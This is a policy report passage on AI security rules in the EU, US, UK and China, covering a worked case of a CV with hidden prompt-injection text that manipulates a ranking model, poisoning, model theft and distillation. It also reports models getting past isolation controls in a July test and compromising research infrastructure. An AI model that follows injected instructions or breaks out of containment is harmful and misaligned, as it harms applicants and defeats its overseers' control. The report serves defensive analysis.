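But Principle 3 also leaves the first judgement to the provider, which has a commercial interest in finding expensive techniques unattainable. If a provider that substitutes its own measures still counts as following the standard, it would get the presumption of conformity partly because of its own argument. This matters more for biometric systems, because only a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can do without an outside assessor. It is unclear whether a provider that relied on substitutes would meet that condition. The principle's legal weight is also uncertain because it appears in the standard's introduction, which by convention contains no requirements. The Commission may want this settled before it cites the standard.

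Principle 4 is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and that the document does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. This caveat is fair, given how many published defences have failed against adaptive attackers. As with the Act, a successful attack would therefore not prove non-compliance with the standard.

### A CV with hidden instructions

The previous section's example of ranking software that receives a CV with a hidden line of white text is a practical test of the draft. In this example, we assume the model scores each CV and the recruiter sees the applicants in order of score.

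The draft improves on the Act's list of threats with a definition of indirect prompt injection that fits almost exactly. It describes an attacker embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes as input, to influence the system's behaviour contrary to its intended use. A note gives documents as one example of data that may contain such instructions.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits the applicant's hidden line poorly. It requires "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, and its illustration is artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system. The hidden line is small in the sense that the recruiter does not notice it, but the attack works because the model follows the words as instructions, and it would work the same way if the applicant hid three pages of them.

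Two other definitions also cover the CV. Model evasion includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on a specific input, as this one does. Data poisoning, unexpectedly, includes poisoning data used during inference, such as the CV. The provider could therefore place the attack under 10.6, 10.3 or 10.1, and the choice may affect which measures and tests apply. A cautious provider would check all three and record its reasons.

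The earlier clauses would make the provider describe its situation first. Under clause 6 it would note that strangers supply the CVs and that the model reads the full text of each file, and it would state whether employers can use the scores to reject people automatically. The assets would include the ranking, other applicants' data and the system prompt with the scoring instructions. The main vulnerability, under clause 7, is that the model receives those instructions and the CV as one text. Under clause 8 the provider would list who might exploit this, including single applicants and a recruitment agency that hides the same line in hundreds of CVs. An applicant might instead use hidden text to make the model reveal its scoring instructions. The draft would class that as a confidentiality attack, because its definition of such attacks expressly covers extracting system prompts.

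Clause 9 covers the risks. The main person harmed is the better-qualified applicant who drops down the list and never finds out. The harm is greatest if no recruiter reads the CVs at the bottom.

The provider then has to choose measures. It could convert each CV to an image and extract the text with character recognition, so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. This would remove most white text with little effort. It would not remove instructions in visible small print or in a sentence that looks like part of a cover letter, so the provider would also need other defences. If it could not retrain the underlying model, Principle 3 would allow it to explain why and describe what it did instead.

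### Testing the software

Clause 11 has subclauses on several kinds of test, including adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. To test the effect of the hidden instruction, the provider could run the 1,000-CV test from the Article 9 example, scoring each CV with and without the instruction and counting how many rise in the ranking. The provider should repeat the runs because language models can give different answers to the same input.

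The result would depend heavily on what the provider assumes the attacker knows, which the draft covers in its own subclause, 11.5.4. A weak attacker might be an applicant who copies a phrase from a website. A stronger one might have a friend in recruitment with access to the same software, and try fifty wordings until one works. A provider that tested only against the copied phrase could report an excellent result that would not hold against the second applicant.

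If none of the 1,000 altered CVs rises and the trials are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate for attacks of this kind is below about 0.3 per cent. An employer that receives 20,000 applications, 400 of them with similar hidden instructions, could still see about one success. The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test.

The provider would also have to decide when to test again. The draft has a subclause on "life cycle triggers" for testing. A sensible trigger here would be a new version of the underlying model, because an instruction that failed on the old version might work on the new one. The supplier may release new versions several times a year.

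Under Clause 12, the provider has to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use. For this software, a useful file would include the exact injections tested, the model version, the assumptions about the attacker, the failures and the reasons for any substitute measures. The instructions for use could warn employers not to reject applicants on the score alone. An authority could repeat the test from such a file, but not from a statement that the provider had "tested for prompt injection".

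Some legal questions would remain even then. The draft's introduction repeats the Act's phrase about unauthorised third parties, but its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems refers to "malicious third parties", following one of the Act's recitals. An applicant who hides text to get an interview is cheating, but may not be malicious. The recruiter who types a jailbreak is still hard to classify, because the draft's definition of direct prompt injection does not address whether the attacker had permission to use the system.

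### Who sets the pass mark

The provider still can't determine from this whether 0.3 per cent is good enough. According to the draft's scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. If those criteria include a maximum success rate for attacks, the standard would settle how well a measure must work, which is the question the Act leaves most open.

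The contents list suggests that the standard does not set numerical thresholds. Acceptance criteria have their own subclause, 11.9, but in the German edition it shares one page with the start of the red-team subclause and of three subclauses on documentation. That leaves room for a few paragraphs, hardly enough to set thresholds for different attacks and kinds of system. The length of a subclause is weak evidence of what it requires, and the drafters may have put more specific criteria among the measures in clause 10. Still, according to the project description, the standard is not specific to any sector, and one number is unlikely to suit both hiring software and a medical device. Such numbers are also hard to set for theoretical reasons.

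The companion draft on risk management, which went out for enquiry in the same month, suggests another reading. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises the draft as requiring providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability. If the cybersecurity standard works the same way, the provider will write down its pass mark before the test, and an inspector will be able to check the result against it. Although the provider would choose the pass mark, it would be objective in the sense that two inspectors would agree on whether the software met it.

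This would have some value, because an inspector could catch a provider that never tested or that lowered its pass mark after a bad result. A provider could also set the mark to suit the use, with a stricter one when no recruiter checks the ranking. But Article 9 already requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so on this point the standard would add little to the Act. It would also fall short of what most people would understand by "objective" in the scope.

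The Commission can still press for a stronger standard, because it asked for objectively verifiable criteria and will assess the finished text before deciding whether to cite it. But its own wording, "where applicable", weakens its position, and after two missed deadlines it has a strong reason to accept a merely adequate standard.

Two providers of hiring software could therefore run the same test and follow the same standard but accept very different failure rates. One might allow 5 successful injections in 1,000, and the other 50, arguing that a recruiter reads every CV anyway. An authority that thought 50 was too many would have to base its case on the word "appropriate" in the Act. If the Official Journal had cited the standard by then, the authority would also bear the burden of proof.

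## How the United States, the United Kingdom and China set security requirements

European drafters seem to have let each provider choose its own pass mark for resisting attacks. China's national standard for generative AI sets pass marks for what a model writes, but none for how well it resists an attacker. The United Kingdom has published a detailed but voluntary code. In the United States, security requirements are binding for some products, such as medical devices, and voluntary for most others.

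### Medical devices in the United States

No US federal statute requires AI systems in general to withstand attacks, although some states regulate the developers of the largest models and several bills are before Congress. Medical devices, however, usually have to pass review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. In December 2022 Congress made cybersecurity part of that review by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

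The section covers any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) broadly interprets the ability to connect. A device meets this criterion even if its maker never meant it to go online, so a USB port used only for servicing is enough.

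The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale and a software bill of materials, an inventory of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must release updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

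Suppose a device marks possible tumours on mammograms, and a researcher shows that a faint pattern in the image makes it miss them. If an attacker could realistically get that pattern into a hospital's images, the weakness might well be critical, and the manufacturer would have to fix it as soon as possible. But the FDA describes a patch as a change to device code, and here the fault is in the model's weights. The manufacturer could retrain the model, but making the device reject images whose origin it cannot verify is an ordinary code change, which would be quicker and is probably the better first response.

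The bill of materials has a similar gap. It covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, and a training dataset is not obviously any of these. A manufacturer could list every component correctly and still omit a poisoned dataset.

FDA issued the current version of its final cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025. Even final guidance contains only recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the statute in another way. FDA's specific advice about attacks on AI is in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA has no guidance yet on devices built on generative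 AI, but it published a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026) and hopes to draft guidance this fiscal year.

According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft's cybersecurity section lists seven risks that makers of cyber devices should address: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer details of its training data. Overfitting means that a model has learned quirks of its training examples that do not hold for new patients.

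Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen without an attacker, but they belong on FDA's list of seven risks because an attacker can also cause or exploit them. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* gives the example of biasing a model by manipulating its training data. The EU's AI Act separates accidents from attacks. FDA's broader list is sensible because a manufacturer whose device gets worse at reading scans from one hospital usually doesn't know at first whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The list doesn't include prompt injection, probably because FDA wrote it with image classifiers and similar devices in mind.

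FDA also recommends defences, which according to HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by a law firm, include adversarial training, checks on training data, cryptographic hashes, differential privacy, access controls and continuous monitoring. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Hashing a dataset reveals later tampering, but it doesn't detect data that was already poisoned when the manufacturer collected it. Differential privacy adds calculated random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one patient.

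Like adversarial training, differential privacy tends to make a model less accurate, which in a cancer detector means missed tumours. A manufacturer that adds such a defence should be able to show that the attack it guards against is likely and harmful enough to justify the lost accuracy. Sometimes it will be right to leave the defence out.

Other parts of the draft would help against attacks, though FDA wrote them mainly with performance in mind. FDA recommends that manufacturers using a pre-trained model specify the dataset it was trained on and how they obtained the model. This would give reviewers a starting point for asking about model poisoning. Manufacturers should also explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they release. FDA says it is concerned that companies might adjust a model to suit the test data, but the same record would show whether anyone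 had tested the model after rounding its weights to run on cheaper hardware, a step that can activate hidden behaviour.

The draft already seems to influence reviews. HLC reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including on data poisoning, and even about products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm links the increase to the draft and to AAMI CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised industry report that lists 15 kinds of threat to machine-learning devices. This is the impression of one law firm, which gives no count and advises companies on such questions. It is plausible, though, because Section 524B lets FDA decide what information it requires, and a manufacturer waiting for permission to sell has little to gain from replying that the guidance is only a draft.

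The section applies when a manufacturer makes a submission to FDA, including one for a modified device. If FDA cleared a device before the section took effect and the manufacturer has not significantly changed it since, the device can therefore stay in use without meeting the section's requirements. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act will leave a similar gap.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

Companies outside regulated sectors have to rely on voluntary guidance, most of it from NIST. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST renamed its current projects, including some of this guidance.

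The most concrete of these is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as access limits, logging and backups. An overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular kind of system. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the aim is to let organisations fit their baseline security measures to their own context.

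NIST plans overlays for five situations: using a generative assistant, using or fine-tuning a predictive model, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An overlay could make a general control much more useful. For example, the principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access it needs. An overlay could specify that an email agent that reads messages from strangers must not also be able to approve payments.

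NIST's progress on the overlays has been slow. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). It intends to turn the outline into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the page still listed no full public draft of any overlay. NIST started with predictive models, although a company that wants help today is more likely to need it with an agent.

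NIST's other main project extends its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to plan their security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST says it covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, and stopping attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns attacks on AI systems. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. The project's page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

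Substantial work on agents began in 2026. In January NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), noting that research by staff of its AI centre had demonstrated the risk of agent hijacking. Some of the defences it described come from ordinary cybersecurity, such as least privilege and "zero trust" design, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Others are new, such as training a model to rank some instructions above others. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, took comments and held listening sessions for it in the spring.

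A series of NIST posts deals with how computer systems should identify agents and decide what they may do. Booth wrote the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October. Agent identity matters for prompt injection because a hijacked agent working under an employee's login can do anything the employee can, and the logs will attribute its actions to the employee. An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions, and a security team can switch it off without locking the employee out.

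NIST has also drafted a taxonomy of attacks on agents. None of this work on agents is final, and companies have been deploying agents for some time.

### Advice on agents from six agencies

While NIST is still drafting, security agencies have given companies simpler advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) jointly with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including CISA and the NSA. The agencies tell organisations to adopt agents cautiously, use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

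The agencies also recommend that organisations include agents in their existing security arrangements, work out in advance what could go wrong, and monitor agents continuously. They suggest asking whether an agent is needed at all, which is rare in official advice on a new technology. For example, a company that wants an agent to fill in a weekly report could first check whether anybody reads the report, and stop producing it if nobody does.

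The agencies sort the dangers into risks of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. These include agents' own behaviour as well as attacks, so the publication covers both attacks and control incidents, which US agencies later distinguished. The distinction makes little difference to an operator deciding what an agent may access, because an agent without access to payroll data cannot leak it, whether or not someone tells it to.

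This advice applies to the office agent with access to a company's email and payments, which the EU's Act probably doesn't cover. Following it would mean removing the agent's access to payments, and perhaps to much of the email. Many companies will find that unrealistic, because this access makes the agent useful. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical systems, and it is hard to see how those uses could count as low-risk. The advice is good for security, but organisations in the sectors it addresses already seem to be ignoring it.

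### The United Kingdom's code of practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. It is far more specific about attacks than Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

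Several provisions deal with particular attacks. Developers must document where they got public training data, and should record at least the address of each page and the time they collected it. If someone later reports that an attacker bought an expired web domain and filled it with poisoned text, the developer can check whether it collected anything from that domain after the sale. Developers must also publish hashes for the model components they share, so that customers can detect a tampered copy. Those that let outside programs query a model must apply controls against attacks made through queries, such as limiting how many a customer can send, which makes copying the model slower and more expensive.

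The code's most useful provision against prompt injection limits an AI system's permissions. Developers and operators must give the system only the access to other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of that access. They must also rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so that they don't rely on the supplier's claims. But the code only recommends using independent security testers.

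Developers must also tell operators about any security threat they find but cannot resolve, and operators must tell end-users. This provision is less obvious than the others but may matter more than any of them. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the developer of almost any product based on a language model has something to disclose. The developer of the software that ranks CVs would have to warn employers that applicants may be able to manipulate the ranking, and employers would have to warn their recruiters, who might then look at the CVs near the bottom.

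The code would not require anyone to warn the applicants. It defines end-users as people who use an AI system, and the applicants do not use it. Another category, "affected entities", covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. An applicant whom the software ranks last is directly affected, so they belong to neither group. Their exclusion is probably a drafting mistake.

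Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one in their organisation, have most of the responsibilities. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and uses it internally is both. Principles 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, which cover topics including threat assessment, infrastructure and testing, apply mainly to both groups. Principle 8, on documentation, applies mainly to developers. Principles 1, 5 and 7, on awareness, assets and supply chains, also apply to data custodians, who control the data a system uses. The code probably doesn't cover businesses that only resell models or academics who build systems purely for research.

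The code gives organisations that sign up a lot of discretion. It says systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but includes no test of whether they do. Operators may also consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. That is reasonable when the operator bears the loss, as it does if a competitor copies its model, but less reasonable when the loss falls on job applicants or patients, because nobody has asked them how much risk they would accept.

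The UK government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later adopted a European standard, EN 304 223. This gives companies outside Britain a reason to look at the code, but following the ETSI standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. A company selling in both Britain and the EU might reasonably use the ETSI standard for its engineering and still need the CEN-CENELEC standard to gain that presumption.

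### China's standard for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 set the sample sizes and pass marks in this table, and the national standard keeps the same approach.

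| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

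The document defines what is acceptable using a list of 31 risks, all about the content of the data or the answers. Eight, including inciting subversion of state power and promoting terrorism, concern what the document calls core socialist values. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical advice.

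The requirements about attacks are much shorter. Providers should keep the training environment separate from the one in which the model serves users, monitor inputs for malicious attacks such as injection, and audit their development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities. None of these measures has a pass mark, and every figure in the table measures content. Chinese regulators use the word "security", which appears in the title, to cover both content and attacks.

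The content tests would catch few attacks. Suppose that one item in every 100,000 in a dataset is poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes even one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. If the sample did include one, the reviewer would probably approve it, because a well-made poisoned item contains nothing offensive. And even if the reviewer rejected it, the dataset would still pass, since the pass mark allows 160 bad items in the sample. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how much objectionable material a dataset contains, but a poor way to find something that an attacker has made rare and ordinary-looking on purpose.

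The refusal test is closer to a jailbreak test, but it uses a fixed set of questions, which an adaptive attacker would reword.

Even as tests of content, China's numerical thresholds are less strict than they appear. A model that answers acceptably 89 per cent of the time would still pass the 90 per cent threshold on a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six, and a provider that failed could draw another sample. Still, a Chinese inspector can say whether a provider met the threshold, which an inspector in Europe may struggle to do. China's approach suggests that fixed numbers are workable where a regulator can define a bad result and sample for it, both of which are harder to do for resistance to attack.

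This standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, and providers use the standard's criteria for that assessment. A company that ignored the criteria would have trouble launching its service. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, when the 2024 document was already in use. The standard's requirements are therefore probably the most widely applied of the AI security requirements discussed here, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with attackers.

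### How voluntary guidance gains force

The UK and US have no general filing system like China's, so they need other ways to get companies to follow their guidance. One is procurement, because a government can refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. US federal agencies must already apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems, and they pass many of these on to contractors. Once NIST finishes an overlay, an agency could make it a condition of a contract without any new law. Congress has gone further for defence, directing the Pentagon in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and include it in its contracting rules.

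Private contracts can also make the UK code's requirements binding, which the code encourages. Under the code, an operator that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the code. Contracts with cloud companies should also support compliance. If a bank's contract for a chatbot requires the supplier to follow ETSI's version of the code, failing to meet a "shall" requirement is a breach of contract, and the bank can claim damages.

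This works best for large customers. A ten-person company that builds hiring software on a major developer's model will have to accept the developer's terms. Suppliers are also unlikely to promise that a system will "withstand" attacks, because nobody can test against attacks that do not exist yet. They will more readily promise specific actions, such as running a set of tests before each release, keeping logs and reporting incidents within a day. These promises are weaker, but customers can check whether the supplier kept them.

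The third route is through the courts. In a negligence case, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed this as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden *B* was less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

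Suppose an agent can approve payments, and requiring a person to confirm each one would cost a company $20,000 a year. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a hidden instruction causes a $500,000 loss, the expected annual loss is $50,000, and the company should have paid for the confirmation. Nobody knows that probability very well, especially when attackers adapt. Guidance helps a claimant here because it shows that experts had warned of the risk and that a precaution was available. A claimant who lost money through a hijacked agent could point out that six government agencies had advised against giving agents broad access.

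Showing that hardly anyone follows that advice would give the company only limited protection, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the same judge's court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time had none. But guidance does not settle a case either, and a judge might think that confining agents to low-risk tasks is too much to expect of an ordinary business. Draft guidance should count for even less because it may change.

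An Ohio law of 2018 gives businesses a defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators and others may similarly use NIST's AI profile as a benchmark of diligence. KPMG sells advice on meeting such benchmarks, so it has an interest in the prediction, but the prediction is reasonable because laws such as Ohio's already use the Cybersecurity Framework this way.

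There is little evidence that companies follow the voluntary guidance. The UK government reports that 80 per cent of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plan, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. But endorsing a principle does not commit a company to following it, and respondents are not typical of the companies that would have to do the work. NIST's overlays and profile are unfinished, so nobody can yet comply with a final version. The best evidence of a change in practice comes from medical devices, where a regulator can hold up a product until the manufacturer answers its questions. The UK's AI code, by contrast, does not provide for anyone to check a company's claim that it follows the code.

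## Rules against stealing or copying AI models

Under the UK's code, developers should limit customers' queries to make their models harder to copy. Governments have made more progress against the theft of model weights. The European Union, California and New York all have laws that deal with such theft from the largest developers, while copying through queries has so far led mainly to accusations and bills that have not become law.

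### Theft and distillation

Stealing a model's weights means getting a very large file out of the developer's systems. A thief might break into a server, use an employee's stolen password or pay an engineer to copy the file. After that, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model. The developer can no longer see what the thief does with it, block harmful requests or take the weights back. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) noted that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked for good.

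In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a cheaper "student" model to imitate it. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Disputes arise when companies distil a competitor's model without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names. The copying company never obtains the teacher's weights, but its model gains some of the teacher's abilities. The teacher's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to solve similar problems.

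A rule against theft can focus on the developer's buildings, computers and staff, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to copy the weights. Distillation uses the same answers that the developer sells to everyone, so the developer can prevent it completely only by not selling access. A rule against distillation therefore has to distinguish someone copying the model from a heavy customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is innocent on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

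### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added protection |
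|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
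| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a fully isolated network, except when serving customers |

The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are much larger than answers. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to extract them, even using the whole connection. The same connection could send 200 characters of text per second to each of 5,000 customers. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

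The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as rough benchmarks and did not specify which level a given model needs.

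The levels also don't cover everything worth stealing. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deals with knowledge of how to build better models. A limit on data leaving the building doesn't stop an employee from passing on that knowledge in a brief conversation.

### Legal duties to protect models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers have had this duty since August 2025, though those with models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these include requesting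 information, demanding access to a model and recalling it.

No technical standard defines "adequate" here. The European Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to reduce the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft to an acceptable level (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on this goal and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. The March 2025 draft set RAND's Security Level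 3 (SL3) as a minimum, but the final version dropped this requirement.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its security provision covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply while promising little, as long as it keeps its promises. Companies can also redact details for security reasons, which is sensible but makes weak promises harder to spot.

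New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 replaced much of the original text with provisions close to those in California's law and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Both the New York and California laws require companies to report certain incidents.

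| | Who must comply | What they must protect | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of these models that sign | The same, until they publish or delete the weights | AI Office | None of its own; Article 55 still applies |
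| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million revenue | Unreleased weights, as their own framework describes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same developers | Broadly the same | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined about $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue, for a single violation in California. Losing the weights would cost the developer far more than California's fine, so the fine adds little incentive to protect them. The publication duty may matter more, because investors and customers can compare companies' promises.

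### The attackers the laws cover and the protection companies have

The Code requires signatories to consider insiders and non-state outside attackers, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. They must also consider any other attackers they expect, and a leading developer would struggle to claim that it doesn't expect states. SB 53's wording covers everyone from disgruntled employees to intelligence agencies, but each company decides which of them its defences should stop. None of these laws specifically requires protection against states, which RAND's top two levels are designed to address.

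Developers publish little about how much protection they have achieved. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders, which puts its stated target somewhat below SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies do not publicly state their RAND levels and that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not even meet SL2.

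Evidence from 2026 also suggests that companies remain well short of SL5, the top security level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls, concentrating on buildings, hardware and staffing that companies must plan years ahead. It aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, a target that would make little sense if developers had already reached SL5. In July, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them during a test and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. Hansen (2026) uses the incident to argue for more regulation in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Nobody stole the weights and no outsider directed the models, but the incident suggests that a skilled insider might be able to do the same.

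Outsiders can rarely verify what companies claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose independent audits that would have access to confidential information and cover protection against model theft. Such audits would be a useful addition to SB 53, because an auditor could read the redacted parts of a company's framework and check whether the company follows them.

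Companies may not be able to comply with a law that required SL5 today. Legislators could instead require each company to name the strongest attacker it can currently stop, have an auditor confirm this, and publish a date for reaching the next level. That would cost much less than SL5 and would show whether companies were getting closer to it.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which count exchanges with its Claude models.

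| Month of accusation | Company accused | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
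| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Anthropic attributed the February total of more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the June figures involved more than 25,000 such accounts. The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they should not be added. They imply a rise from about 640,000 exchanges a day to 1.6 million, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

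According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the September figures, the companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services that open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer using a coding agent might generate hundreds of requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also affect real customers. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on queries made with the same credentials, but someone with thousands of accounts can get around it.

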